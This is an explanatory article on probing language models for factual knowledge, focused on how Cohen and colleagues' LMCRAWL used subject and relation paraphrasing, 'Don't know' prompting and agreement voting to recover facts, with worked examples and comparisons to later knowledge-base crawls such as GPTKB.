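# Recovering facts from a language model by rephrasing the subject or the relation of a query

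## What is a fact probe, and how can a fact go missing from its results?

A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict which word comes next. Many facts in that text leave a trace in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so the model can often answer a question such as "Where was Alan Turing born?" without a search engine or database. But it may answer wrongly, or reply "Don't know", and then give the right answer when asked about "the father of computing" instead of Alan Turing, or about his "birthplace" instead of his "place of birth". Changing the name is called subject paraphrasing, and changing the words for the relation is called relation paraphrasing. In *Crawling The Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models*, Cohen, Geva and colleagues (2023) used both to recover facts they had lost by letting a model answer "Don't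 know". To judge such a recovery, readers need to know how researchers test a model for facts and the different ways a test can miss one.

### Triples, blanks and questions

Factual probing usually represents a fact as a fact triple, which consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Alan Turing, place of birth, London). Researchers give a model the subject and the relation, then check the object it returns. They can take the correct answers from Wikidata, a public database maintained by volunteers that holds millions of facts in roughly this form.

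To query a model about a triple, we have to put the triple into words. The subject has several surface forms ("Alan Turing", "Alan Mathison Turing", "A. M. Turing"), and the relation has several wordings. A phrasing is one surface form of the subject combined with one wording of the relation.

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, started the practice with cloze sentences, which have a blank to fill in, such as "Alan Turing was born in ___." They wrote one template by hand for each relation and inserted different subjects. This suited models of the time such as Google's BERT, which was trained to predict hidden words from the text on both sides. Most current models generate text from left to right and cannot use anything after the blank. Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024) point out in *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* that a fill-in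 test can therefore underestimate these models.

The other common format is a plain question. In *KAMEL*, Kalo and Fichtel (2022) wrote one short question for each of 234 relations and put a few answered questions before the real question so that the model would copy the format. Cohen and colleagues also showed the model worked examples, but reduced the question to a subject and a relation, like "Alan Turing # place of birth".

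### How the model's output becomes an answer

What a model computes in either case is a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. Something then has to turn the probabilities into an answer. For a one-word blank, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, write the rule as

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y' \in V} P(y' \mid x, t_r)$$

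The prediction $\hat{y}$ is the word $y'$ in the vocabulary $V$ with the highest probability, given the subject $x$ and the wording $t_r$ chosen for the relation $r$. The probe counts the fact as known if $\hat{y}$ matches the answer key. A model that writes longer answers can repeatedly add the most likely token to the text and predict again, which is called greedy decoding. The alternative is sampling, which draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, so the same question can produce different answers on different tries. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draws favour the likely tokens.

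The choice matters most when the top answers have similar probabilities. For "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ___", the larger version of BERT gave Rome and Florence almost the same probability, about 17 percent each, with Rome ranked first. Conti was born in Florence, so the highest-probability rule counts this as a failure, but three random draws from the same probabilities would include Florence at least once about 42 percent of the time.

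### Why one wording gives only a lower bound

In tests by Petroni and colleagues on 41 Wikidata relations, the larger BERT ranked the right object first for 32.3 percent of the facts. It did far better on one-to-one relations such as capital cities (74.5 percent) than on many-to-many relations (24.3 percent). But the right object was in the top ten for around 60 percent of the facts, which suggests that the 32.3 percent figure leaves out some facts stored in the model.

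Petroni and colleagues noticed that some templates worked better than others for the same relation, and concluded that they were measuring a lower bound on what the model knows. Jiang and colleagues made this the centre of their paper. A model may have met Turing's birthplace in a sentence of quite another shape from the one in the probe, they argued, and a query that fails to bring out the fact is no proof that the fact is missing. In symbols, if $K_t$ is the set of facts that the model gets right under wording $t$, and $K$ is everything it could state under some wording or other, then

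$$|K_t| \le \left|\bigcup_t K_t\right| \le |K|$$

Adding a wording can enlarge the union in the middle and can never shrink it.

Jiang and colleagues open with an example about DirectX, a set of programming tools made by Microsoft. BERT's first choice was Intel for "DirectX is developed by ___" and Microsoft for "DirectX is created by ___". The second wording changed the answer by lowering Intel's probability from about 35 percent to 10 percent, while Microsoft's stayed at about 11 percent. They then combined many prompts per relation, which raised accuracy further.

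Some right answers are guesses, but the lower-bound argument counts every right answer as a fact the model has learned. A rule that ignores the subject and always names the most common object for each relation scores 22.0 percent on the same 41 relations. Kalo and Fichtel cite work attributing most of the performance on this benchmark to educated guessing and to patterns picked up from training examples. Extra phrasings make this worse, since each one is another chance to guess a common answer correctly, such as "London" for the birthplace of a famous English person. The inequality still holds for what a model can be brought to state, but as a bound on what the model has learned, it needs some allowance for guessing.

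### Precision and coverage

Two numbers describe the outcome of a probe, precision, which is the share of the stated facts that are true, and coverage, which is the number of true facts obtained. Coverage is a count rather than a percentage because the total number of true facts is often unknown. Cohen and colleagues found that Wikidata lacked many correct facts that their model produced, so they counted the facts they could verify.

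Suppose a model must answer ten questions about Turing. It gets six right and four wrong, so its precision is 60 percent and its coverage is six. In "Don't know" prompting, the model is also shown examples in which the correct reply is "Don't know", and giving that reply is called abstention. If the model now abstains on three of the four questions it got wrong and two of the six it got right, it gives five answers, four of them correct. Its precision rises to 80 percent, and its coverage falls to four.

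Abstention alone cannot raise coverage, and it raises precision only when it removes a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones. A model that declined at random would lose facts without gaining precision. This nearly happened to a small model in *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark in which models answer using retrieved documents. After its developers fine-tuned it to abstain, its overall accuracy fell from 49.1 to 22.7 percent, while its accuracy on the questions it attempted was barely higher than the original model's (52.2 against 50.3 percent).

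The trade-off is usually better than this. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, asked GPT-5 mini questions about mostly obscure entities, with and without an instruction to reply "I don't know" when uncertain. With the instruction, the share of questions it answered, which they call coverage, fell from 97 to 29 percent, while precision, the share of those answers that were true, rose from 47 to 78 percent. That works out to about 45 true facts per hundred questions without the instruction and 23 with it, so about half the true facts were lost. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, had four leading models from four companies answer each question twice and abstain if they judged their own two answers inconsistent. All four gave fewer wrong answers and fewer right ones.

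A model can also decline often and make far fewer errors while losing few correct answers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports results for two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52 percent of the questions, answered 22 percent correctly and got 26 percent wrong. The older o4-mini declined 1 percent, answered 24 percent correctly and got 75 percent wrong. Because these are different models, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of declining.

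### Four ways to lose a fact

Suppose a probe's results don't include (Alan Turing, place of birth, London). The omission has at least four possible causes, and rephrasing the query can fix only two of them.

A fact may be missing because the model never learned it. Kalai and colleagues prove that facts without repeated support in the training text produce unavoidable errors in the first stage of training. In their simplified setting, if a fifth of birthdays appear exactly once in that text, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. How often facts go unlearned depends heavily on the model. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) gave models a Wikipedia passage cut off just before the object, and counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply the object in that very favourable context. By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encode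 95 to 98 percent of the facts, and Gemma3 1B, a very small model, encodes about 15 percent. The figures would presumably be lower for facts from less-read sources than Wikipedia. If a model has not encoded a fact, no rephrasing can recover it, and a correct answer to a reworded query is a guess or an inference from something else.

A fact can also go missing because the grader marks a correct answer wrong. Turing was born in Maida Vale, a district of London, but a program that looks for the string "London" will mark "Maida Vale" wrong. In an example from Petroni and colleagues, the key for "English bulldog is a subclass of ___" is "dog", but BERT's first choice, with a probability of about 74 percent, was "dogs". Kalo and Fichtel describe a model that answers "USA" where the key has "United States of America". They also note that if the key listed only English as Barack Obama's language,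 Indonesian would be marked wrong, though he speaks it too. They therefore accepted alternative names and several objects per question. Zhao and colleagues reduce words to their dictionary forms, so that "guitars" matches "a guitar".

Many researchers now use a second language model to grade answers, which helps with spelling and synonyms. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that graders working from a reference answer can still reject a correct answer that is less specific than the reference, such as "England" for Turing. Calderon and colleagues gave their grader a separate label for answers at the wrong level of detail and left those answers out of the score. The reference answers can also be wrong. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* estimates that dataset's error rate at about 3 percent.

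A grading miss calls for a better grader, but rephrasing the query can appear to fix it, which inflates the count of recovered facts. Jiang and colleagues found that "is a type of" scored 22.7 points higher than "is a subclass of". Some of that gain may come only from the model switching its answer from plural to singular, since English speakers say "a type of dog" and not "a type of dogs".

Rephrasing could repair the two remaining losses. In one, as in the DirectX case, the model gives a wrong answer, perhaps "Manchester", although another phrasing would have produced "London". A researcher cannot distinguish this from a fact the model never learned by using a single query, because the wrong answer looks the same either way. If a second phrasing does produce "London", the model has given two different answers. A researcher can check them against an answer key, but someone who wanted to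 find out where Turing was born cannot tell which is right.

In the other, the model declines although it could have answered. Such a fact can be called withheld, as long as the word describes only behaviour. The model produced "Don't know" here and produces "London" under other conditions, which doesn't imply any intent to conceal. Cohen and colleagues similarly define belief by behaviour, as whatever the model states, and knowledge as a belief that is true.

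Withheld facts are common enough to be worth trying to recover. Zong and colleagues made the model give its best guess after each "I don't know". Before guessing, GPT-5 mini had given only 47 percent of the answers it could get right, and by the same figures, more than a third of its refusals were on questions it then guessed correctly. Llama 3 8B, an older and smaller model, answered only 0.2 percent of the questions when told it could decline.

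Forcing the model to answer is therefore the obvious way to recover these facts, and it needs no paraphrases, but it also brings back every error that abstention had removed. GPT-5 mini's forced guesses were right only about 36 percent of the time. Rephrasing has to do better than that to be worth the extra queries.

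## How did subject and relation paraphrasing first recover lost facts?

Cohen and colleagues wanted to convert what a language model knows into a knowledge graph, so that people could inspect and search it like a database. A knowledge graph is a network of fact triples in which each entity is a point and each relation is a labelled link. To keep false facts out of the graph, they let the model answer "Don't know", accepting that this would also lose some true facts. They then turned to rephrasing the queries to recover those facts.

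Cohen and colleagues named their system LMCRAWL. Like a web crawler, it starts from a single seed entity, collects facts about it, and can then move on to the entities it has just discovered. They used text-davinci-002, a 2022 model in OpenAI's GPT-3 family, without further training. Each step is a text prompt, and the model itself supplies the relations, alternative names and alternative wordings.

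### From one name to many queries

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the procedure with Barack Obama. It begins with subject paraphrasing, in which the model completes the prompt "Barack Obama is also known as". They sampled three completions, which gives up to three extra names. For Alan Turing, one such name is "The father of computing". Nobody checks the names against an outside list, so a name can be a poor fit. Some people, for example, would take "the father of computing" to mean Charles Babbage.

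The next step is relation generation, in which the model lists the kinds of fact that apply to the entity. The prompt shows seven other entities, each with relations taken from Wikidata. The painter René Magritte has "place of birth", "spouse" and "native language", and the Norwegian town of Stryn has "head of government" and "country". The model then writes a list for Obama. It can name any relation, and for sports teams it repeatedly produced some that Wikidata lacks, such as "mascot" and "largest win". Cohen and colleagues ran this step under every name they had collected, so a second name can add relations that the model left out under the first, as well as answers that it failed to give.

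Suppose "spouse" is on the list. For relation paraphrasing, Cohen and colleagues used three instructions:

- "'spouse' may be described as"
- "'spouse' refers to"
- "please describe 'spouse' in a few words:"

One paraphrase was "a person's husband or wife", which gave the query "Barack Obama # a person's husband or wife". Others were much worse. "Notable work" became "a work of 'great value' or a work of 'importance'", which is too vague to suggest a book or a painting. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the model sometimes produced nonsense for both names and relations, but they report that it answered "Don't know" to most of the resulting queries, which limited the harm. Good paraphrases made up for some of the facts lost when the model abstained.

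The last step is object generation, where the model answers each query. It may give several objects at once, such as "Sasha Obama # Malia Obama" for Obama's children. Cohen and colleagues kept an object only if at least two wordings of the relation had produced it. If $r$ is the original relation, $P(r)$ the set of its paraphrases, and $O(e, r')$ the set of objects that the model returns for entity $e$ under wording $r'$, the condition for keeping the triple $(e, r, o)$ is

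$$\left|\{\, r' \in \{r\} \cup P(r) : o \in O(e, r') \,\}\right| \ge 2$$

The original query and three paraphrases make four wordings, and a fact enters the graph if any two produce it. The model could reply "Don't know" to "Barack Obama # spouse", and the graph would still gain Michelle Obama if two of the paraphrases produced her name. The rule can also exclude a true fact if the model returns it only under the original wording. Cohen and colleagues state no such rule for names, and pool what the model returns under each one.

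This procedure takes many queries. If an entity's four names all lead to the same ten relations, and each relation has four wordings, it takes 3 queries to get the names, 4 to list the relations, 30 to paraphrase them and 160 to ask for objects, or 197 in total. With only one name and one wording per relation, it takes 11.

### Examples of "Don't know"

To show the model when to decline, Cohen and colleagues found questions it couldn't answer by asking it about facts in Wikidata and noting its mistakes. In their hypothetical example, the model names Klay Thompson, a basketball player, as Bill Clinton's child. They would conclude that the model doesn't know who Clinton's children are and add the question to the prompt with "Don't know" as its answer.

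The finished prompt has ten worked examples. Five are questions of this kind, mostly about obscure subjects, such as the birthplace of the footballer Ferydoon Zandi and the head of government of Apayao, a province of the Philippines. The other five are questions the model had answered correctly. The plain prompt used for comparison has eight examples, all with real answers.

Some of the resulting "Don't know" replies are not lost facts. The paper gives "Don't know" as the desired reply to a query about Queen Elizabeth II's date of death, and she was still alive when OpenAI released text-davinci-002.

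The way Cohen and colleagues chose the examples is a little inconsistent with the rest of their method, though. They took one wrong answer as enough to show that the model lacked a fact, while the paraphrasing steps rely on the possibility that another wording will recover it. Both prompts even include the same question about the mother of the cellist Kristin von der Goltz, which is answered "Kirsti Hjort" in the plain prompt and "Don't know" in the other. The model may well have lacked all five facts, but they don't report trying other wordings before choosing the examples.

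### What each component added

Cohen and colleagues ran an ablation, removing parts of the system to see what each contributed. They used 20 hand-picked validation entities, including Obama, Turing, ABBA, Paris, *Moby-Dick* and the medieval legal writer Eike von Repgow. A one-hop graph contains facts about the starting entity, or seed, and a two-hop graph adds facts about the entities found in the first hop. In the table, "facts" is the average number of verified facts per seed, and the number after each ± is apparently the standard deviation across the 20 seeds.

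| Version | Precision, one hop (%) | Facts, one hop | Precision, two hops (%) | Facts, two hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, sampling | 64.9 ± 20.2 | 22.2 ± 9.7 | 40.0 ± 9.5 | 224.0 ± 81.1 |
| Plain, greedy | 77.5 ± 17.4 | 12.5 ± 6.0 | 55.9 ± 9.7 | 87.8 ± 39.7 |
| "Don't know", sampling | 71.4 ± 19.9 | 17.7 ± 9.4 | 54.7 ± 8.6 | 144.0 ± 83.5 |
| "Don't know", greedy | 82.9 ± 16.0 | 10.2 ± 5.9 | 72.4 ± 7.5 | 45.8 ± 30.3 |
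| The same, with relation paraphrases | 80.9 ± 17.0 | 12.7 ± 5.4 | not reported | not reported |
| The same, with subject paraphrases | 80.6 ± 17.0 | 12.2 ± 7.0 | not reported | not reported |
| Both kinds of paraphrase (LMCRAWL) | 88.3 ± 8.2 | 13.0 ± 5.9 | 86.4 ± 6.1 | 69.8 ± 52.9 |

In one-hop graphs with greedy decoding, "Don't know" prompting reduced the number of true facts by 2.3 per seed. Relation paraphrasing then raised it by 2.5, subject paraphrasing by 2.0, and the two together by 2.8, so the full system produced slightly more true facts than the plain one. These are totals, so the facts gained may not be the same ones that were lost.

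The last section ended with an alternative that takes less compute, which is to make the model answer anyway. The ablation allows a rough comparison. Dividing the number of true facts by the precision gives the approximate number of statements in each graph, and subtracting the true ones leaves the errors. Going from "Don't know" back to the plain prompt adds about 3.8 statements per seed, of which 60 percent are true. Relation paraphrasing adds about 3.4, of which 74 percent are true, and subject paraphrasing adds about 2.8, of which 71 percent are true. On these averages, either kind of paraphrasing does somewhat better than forcing an answer, though it still brings back some errors. Using both kinds together lowers the number of errors from about 2.1 per seed to 1.7 and raises the number of true facts.

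The two-hop graphs lost much more, with "don't know" prompting removing 42.0 true facts per seed and the paraphrases restoring 24.0, or 57 percent. Some of the difference from the one-hop result probably arises because the crawler never collects facts about an entity that drops out at the first hop. But the plain graph's count of 87.8 facts is also slightly too high. If the model wrongly named Klay Thompson as Clinton's child, the crawler would collect facts about Thompson, and the true ones would count as verified. Part of the loss may therefore be facts about entities that didn't belong in the graph.

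The two-hop results look best on precision, which paraphrasing raised from 72.4 to 86.4 percent. The estimated number of errors per graph fell from about 69 in the plain version to 17 with "Don't know" and to 11 when paraphrases were added. The ablation doesn't test paraphrasing without the two-wording rule, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the rule and how much from the paraphrases themselves.

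Cohen and colleagues also tried sampling, drawing three answers to each query at a temperature of 0.8, a fairly random setting. With "Don't know" prompting and no paraphrases, this produced 144.0 true facts per two-hop graph, more than twice as many as LMCRAWL, but also about 119 false ones. Someone who only wanted coverage and had a good way to check facts afterwards might prefer sampling. Cohen and colleagues wanted a graph that people could trust without further checking, and they did not report a version that combined sampled answers with paraphrases.

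The paper gives only averages, so we can't compare results seed by seed, which would settle whether the gains in the number of facts are real. If the reported spreads of around six facts in the one-hop rows are standard deviations, the average of 20 seeds has a standard error of about 1.3 facts. Treating the rows as independent samples, the one-hop gain of 2.8 facts is about one and a half standard errors, which is weak evidence, and the two-hop gain of 24.0 facts is a little under two. These estimates are too pessimistic, because every version ran on the same seeds and much of the spread arises because some seeds, such as Paris, have more facts to find than others, such as Eike von Repgow. The two-hop gain in precision is more than six standard errors, so it is secure on any reading. The drops of about two points in one-hop precision when either kind of paraphrase is used alone are too small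 to mean much.

### Results on new entities

Cohen and colleagues had used the validation entities to choose the prompt format and other design details, so the results above may overstate how well the method works. They kept 120 other entities for the final test. The main test set had 100 of these, four from each of 25 categories such as politicians and scientists. They picked two of each four at random from the whole category and two from the thousand entities with the most facts in Wikidata, so the set mixed obscure and fairly prominent entities. The other 20 are very well known and include Aristotle, Canada and Lionel Messi.

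| Test set and depth | Precision, plain greedy (%) | Precision, LMCRAWL (%) | Facts, plain greedy | Facts, LMCRAWL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main 100, one hop | 54.6 ± 8.2 | 83.3 ± 7.9 | 6.2 ± 2.8 | 5.4 ± 1.1 |
| Main 100, two hops | 43.4 ± 6.1 | 82.0 ± 7.5 | 26.1 ± 5.5 | 21.4 ± 4.7 |
| Well-known 20, one hop | 80.3 ± 8.4 | 91.5 ± 11.4 | 14.4 ± 3.9 | 11.0 ± 4.6 |
| Well-known 20, two hops | 62.1 ± 7.3 | 90.9 ± 4.9 | 82.3 ± 15.4 | 61.2 ± 25.1 |

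Precision also improved on the new entities, and by more than before on the main set, but coverage did not fully recover. LMCRAWL produced fewer true facts than the plain version in all four comparisons, by 13 and 18 percent on the main set and by 24 and 26 percent on the well-known entities. The test had no version with "Don't know" alone, so it doesn't measure how many facts abstention removed or how many the paraphrases restored. The only evidence that paraphrasing recovers lost facts in this system therefore comes from the 20 validation entities.

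The test does show that the components are worth using together. On the main set, they removed about four of the five errors in a one-hop graph and less than one true fact, on average. The advantage grows with distance from the seed, because each wrong entity becomes the starting point for more wrong statements. Between the first hop and the second, the plain version's precision on well-known entities fell from 80.3 to 62.1 percent, while LMCRAWL's hardly changed. Cohen and colleagues stopped at two hops partly because of these accumulating errors and partly because of the cost.

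Fame also made a large difference, with LMCRAWL finding about twice as many one-hop facts for the well-known entities as for the main set. Among the people in the validation set, the number of facts it extracted correlated at 0.61 with the number in Wikidata, although the procedure treats famous and obscure entities the same way.

### Checking the facts

Cohen and colleagues checked facts by hand, using Google, Wikipedia and similar sources, for all the graphs of well-known entities and all the one-hop graphs in the main test set. They also hand-checked a random 20 percent of the triples from the two-hop graphs. For the rest, a program sent the subject and relation to Google and marked the triple correct if the object appeared in the first 40 words of the result.

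They then measured how often this program was wrong by inspecting 500 triples it had marked correct and 500 it had marked incorrect. They found that 4.1 percent of the triples marked correct were false, and 22 percent of those marked incorrect were true, usually because the search or the string matching had missed them. They concluded that their precision figures are probably too low.

That is right for the plain version but not really for LMCRAWL. If the program marks a share $p$ of the triples as correct, the measured error rates imply a true precision of

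$$0.959\,p + 0.22\,(1 - p)$$

This is higher than $p$ when $p is below about 84 percent, and lower when $p$ is above it. The correction adds more to a graph with many rejected triples, because more true ones are among them. Cohen and colleagues do not list the validation graphs among those checked by hand, so the ablation presumably relied on the program. Correcting the ablation's two-hop rows raises the plain version from 55.9 to about 63 percent and leaves LMCRAWL at about 86. It also lowers the share of lost facts that the paraphrases recovered from 57 to roughly 42 percent. These are estimates, since the error rates come from a pooled sample of plain and LMCRAWL triples and may differ between the two, but they suggest that "about half" is a safer description of the two-hop recovery than any exact figure.

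The totals also depend on what counts as a fact. The published graph for Alan Turing includes his given name, Alan, and his family name, Turing, which a model can copy from the question. It also includes facts that the model has to know, such as Sherborne School and a birthplace in Paddington, London. The one clear error that Cohen and colleagues noticed in the graph was that computer science is named after Turing. To avoid counting a fact twice, they removed any triple whose words overlapped almost entirely with those of another, with a score above 0.85 on a scale where 1 means identical words. This catches small variations in wording but would not catch "country of citizenship, United Kingdom" beside "nationality, British", a pair that scores about 0.36, so some of the totals may include the same information twice.

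### What later crawlers did about phrasing

Later researchers extracted far more facts by dropping most of the rephrasing. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, built a knowledge base called GPTKB from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. They abandoned LMCRAWL's separate queries for each relation because these "do not scale". Instead, they prompted the model once per entity to "return all facts that you know for the subject" as triples. They then used a second prompt to identify the objects that were named entities, which became the next subjects.

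They started from Vannevar Bush, an American engineer who imagined linked documents in 1945. They sent 5.8 million entities to the model and collected 101 million triples in 27 hours for about $3,500. That is about 17 triples per entity prompt, whereas LMCRAWL would need about 15 queries for each verified fact, by the count given earlier.

A single prompt contains no relation query to reword. The model selects which relations to mention as it writes, and it can decline only by leaving facts out or by returning an empty list for an unfamiliar entity, which it did for about half of them. If it leaves out where someone was born, nothing in the output shows that the fact is missing. The triples also varied in quality, with 31 percent of a sample rated true, 61 percent plausible, and 8 percent implausible or false in an automatic check against web search results.

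GPTKB paraphrased some subjects by accident. The crawler treated every new string as a new entity, so it asked about "The Elbe River", "River Elbe", "Elbe River", "river Elbe" and "Elbe" separately. The five sets of triples overlapped considerably in meaning, but the river was 1,094 kilometres long under three of the names and 1,091 under the other two. Hu and colleagues treated these as duplicates to clean up, and they merged people whose names and birth dates matched and whose triples overlapped enough. They also asked about Vannevar Bush 100 times with an unchanged prompt. In the largest group of similar runs, the model gave about 21 triples per run but 79 different ones across all 52 runs, some of them just rewordings. A single pass therefore misses some of what the same prompt can produce, as well as anything other prompts might add, so Hu and colleagues call their result a lower bound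 on the model's knowledge.

In *GPTKB v1.5*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with a stronger model, GPT-4.1, and report 100 million triples about 6.1 million entities for $14,136. In a sample of 1,000 triples, 75.5 percent were true and 19.5 percent false. Rephrasing did not cause the much higher share of true statements, because the method still used one prompt per entity.

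The next version deals with names directly, but for a different purpose. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) explain in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* that earlier crawls split one entity into several entries and lumped different entities together. Their system decides during the crawl whether each new name belongs to an existing entity. It shows the model the name, the triple it came from and the most similar existing entities, and the model picks one of them, labels the name as new or abstains. The finished knowledge base, described in *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026), contains 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million entities. Human checkers found 94.5 percent of 200 sampled triples to be true. The United States has 128 names in it, and "The Big Apple" leads to New York City.

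Those lists of names could readily supply subject paraphrases, and they come from the model itself, as LMCRAWL's did, but the crawler doesn't use them that way. In *GPTKB Studio*, a tool that lets anyone run the same kind of crawl on a topic of their choice, Giordano, Hu and Razniewski (2026) note that the crawler doesn't explore a name again after merging it into an existing entity. On the topic of ancient Babylon, crawls averaged 5,191 triples with merging and 9,533 without it. Much of the difference must be repetition, but some of it could be facts that the model gives only under a second name, and the comparison can't separate the two. Merging also raised the number of model calls per triple from 0.27 to 2.32. The newest crawlers therefore make several calls for each fact again, as LMCRAWL did, but they use them to work out which names go together rather than to ask again under another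 name.

Repeated runs keep some of LMCRAWL's requirement for agreement. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2025) crawled three narrow topics ten times each with identical settings and kept the triples that appeared in at least three runs. The total number of entities was fairly stable from run to run, but only a third to a half of their names matched exactly. For King Hammurabi of Babylon, one run gave 14 triples and another gave 40, including all of those 14. Requiring agreement across runs filters out one-off statements, but it can't recover a fact that the prompt never elicits, because every run uses the same prompt. The study also measured only how stable the results were, not how many were true.

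They also varied the starting entity, the temperature, the model and the prompt language. Language made the biggest difference, with yields for Babylon ranging from 412 entities in Turkish to 11,759 in Italian. The Italian crawl never finished, because the model kept inventing slightly longer names for things it had already listed, so its total is weak evidence of how much the model knew. The difference was smaller in a more recent case, where Giordano and colleagues got 63,900 statements about San Francisco from Google's Gemma 4 26B in Spanish and 51,200 in English.

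Giordano and Razniewski left rewording the prompt within one language to future work. *Probing the Knowledge Boundary* (2026) uses a more elaborate set of prompts to extract what models know about technical subjects. It reports a small test of rewording, in which replacing "subject matter expert" with "domain specialist" and "knowledge points" with "knowledge statements" raised the number of extracted items by about 6 percent, from 4,567 to 4,857. Both changes were to the instructions, not to the name of a subject or relation, and comparing the totals can't show how many individual items changed.

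## Why can asking in several ways give both more facts and fewer errors?

When Cohen and colleagues used both kinds of paraphrase, the number of true facts and the precision both rose, although extra queries normally bring extra errors. They had combined pooling with voting. Pooling means accepting an answer if any phrasing produces it, which raises coverage, while voting means accepting it only if enough phrasings produce it, which removes errors. Asking many times and requiring modest agreement can add some facts and remove some errors.

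### Pooling and voting in numbers

Suppose we ask a model about 200 facts, 100 of which it has encoded. For each encoded fact, every phrasing has a 0.5 chance of producing the right object. For each of the other 100, every phrasing has a 0.1 chance of producing one particular wrong object. Otherwise the model replies "Don't know". Suppose also that the results of different phrasings are independent.

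Asking each question once gives 50 true statements and 10 false ones, a precision of 83 percent. If we ask in four ways and accept any answer, the chance of missing an encoded fact falls to $0.5^4$, or about 0.06, so we get 94 true statements. But the chance of picking up a wrong object rises to $1 - 0.9^4$, or about 0.34, so we also get 34 false statements, and precision falls to 73 percent.

Now suppose we accept an object only if at least two of the four phrasings produce it. If each phrasing produces it with chance $p$, the chance of acceptance is

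$$1 - (1-p)^4 - 4p(1-p)^3$$

where the subtracted terms are the chances that no phrasing produces the object and that exactly one does. This comes to 0.69 for the encoded facts and 0.05 for the others, so we get 69 true statements and 5 false ones, a precision of 93 percent. Both numbers are better than with a single query.

Two given phrasings agree on the right object with chance 0.25 and on the wrong one with chance 0.01, so requiring agreement raises the right object's advantage from 5-to-1 to 25-to-1. Any one pair finds fewer facts than a single query, but four phrasings contain six pairs, which give six chances to find each fact.

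| Rule | True statements | False statements | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One phrasing | 50 | 10 | 83 |
| Any of four | 94 | 34 | 73 |
| Two of four | 69 | 5 | 93 |
| Three of four | 31 | 0.4 | 99 |
| Three of ten | 95 | 7 | 93 |

As the table shows, voting doesn't always raise coverage. Requiring three of four phrasings to agree loses more than a third of the facts a single query finds. With ten phrasings, requiring three to agree finds about as many facts as pooling four, with the same precision as the two-of-four rule, but it takes ten queries per fact.

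The example favors voting in one respect, because every encoded fact is fairly easy to bring out. The two-of-four rule is less likely than a single query to find a fact that appears under fewer than about 23 percent of phrasings. Such facts are good candidates for recovery, but they would need pooling or many more phrasings. The example also puts voting at a disadvantage, because there is only one wrong object for the model to repeat. If the same errors were spread evenly over ten wrong objects, the two-of-four rule would accept fewer than one false statement instead of five.

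### When phrasings fail together

It is unrealistic to assume that the answers to different phrasings are independent, because they all come from the same model parameters. If the model strongly associates a person with the wrong city, most phrasings will probably produce that city.

In the extreme case, the model gives 50 of the encoded facts under every phrasing and the other 50 under none, and repeats the same 10 errors each time. Four phrasings then give the same result as one, whatever the rule. If half of the facts behave in this all-or-nothing way and the other half vary independently between phrasings, the two-of-four rule gives 59 true statements and 8 false ones, a precision of 89 percent. That is still better than one query, but the gain is about half what it would be if all the facts varied independently.

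*Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of voting in competition mathematics, expresses the loss as an effective number of votes:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

Here $N$ is the number of attempts and $\rho$ is the average correlation between the errors of two attempts. At a correlation of 0.3, four attempts are equivalent to 2.1 independent ones, and eight are equivalent to 2.6. The equivalent number never exceeds $1/\rho$, or 3.3, however many attempts we add. To lower the correlation, the study prompted different attempts to use different strategies, such as working backwards, but this didn't help.

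Correlation can also change which rule is best. Suppose the right answers are independent, as in the first example, but the 10 errors appear under every phrasing. Accepting an answer given under any of four phrasings yields 94 true statements and 10 false ones. Requiring it under at least two yields 69 true and the same 10 false, so voting loses 25 facts and removes no errors. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) models this more generally and finds that, when errors are shared, even a very large committee still makes some mistakes and the best voting threshold can shift.

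Shared errors can be very common. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent. The models chose from fixed options, which leaves few ways to be wrong, so the 87 percent figure probably overstates the problem for open questions. But several phrasings put to one model have more in common than 15 different models do.

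### Two early attempts to combine prompts

Jiang and colleagues combined prompts before Cohen and colleagues built their crawler. They searched Wikipedia for sentences containing both the subject and the object of a known triple and turned the words linking them into prompts, keeping up to 40 per relation. They also paraphrased prompts by translating them into German and back. They then averaged the log probabilities that the best prompts gave to each object. If one prompt makes an object very unlikely, that prompt alone can come close to ruling it out. They also tried giving each prompt a weight, learned from about 950 answered examples per relation.

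With the smaller BERT model, the handwritten prompts got 31.1 percent of facts right, the best single prompt per relation got 34.1 percent, and the weighted combination got 39.6 percent. Counting a fact as right if any prompt produced it raised the score to 52.6 percent, but this requires an answer key to pick out the right answer. The 13-point gap between the last two scores consists of facts that some prompt produced but the combination did not select, along with some lucky guesses.

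Guessing explains at most part of the gain from combining. Jiang and colleagues also computed a score that gives each distinct object equal weight, so always naming the most common object gets only 2.2 percent. The weighted combination still raised that score, though by less, from 22.8 to 26.6 percent.

More prompts did not always help. With the larger BERT, accuracy was 39.4 percent for the best prompt, 40.6 for an equal average of the best three and 38.4 for the best five, so including the weaker prompts gave a worse result than using the best one alone. The learned weights avoided this by giving most of the weight to one prompt, but learning them requires a set of known answers for every relation, which a crawler that invents its own relations doesn't have.

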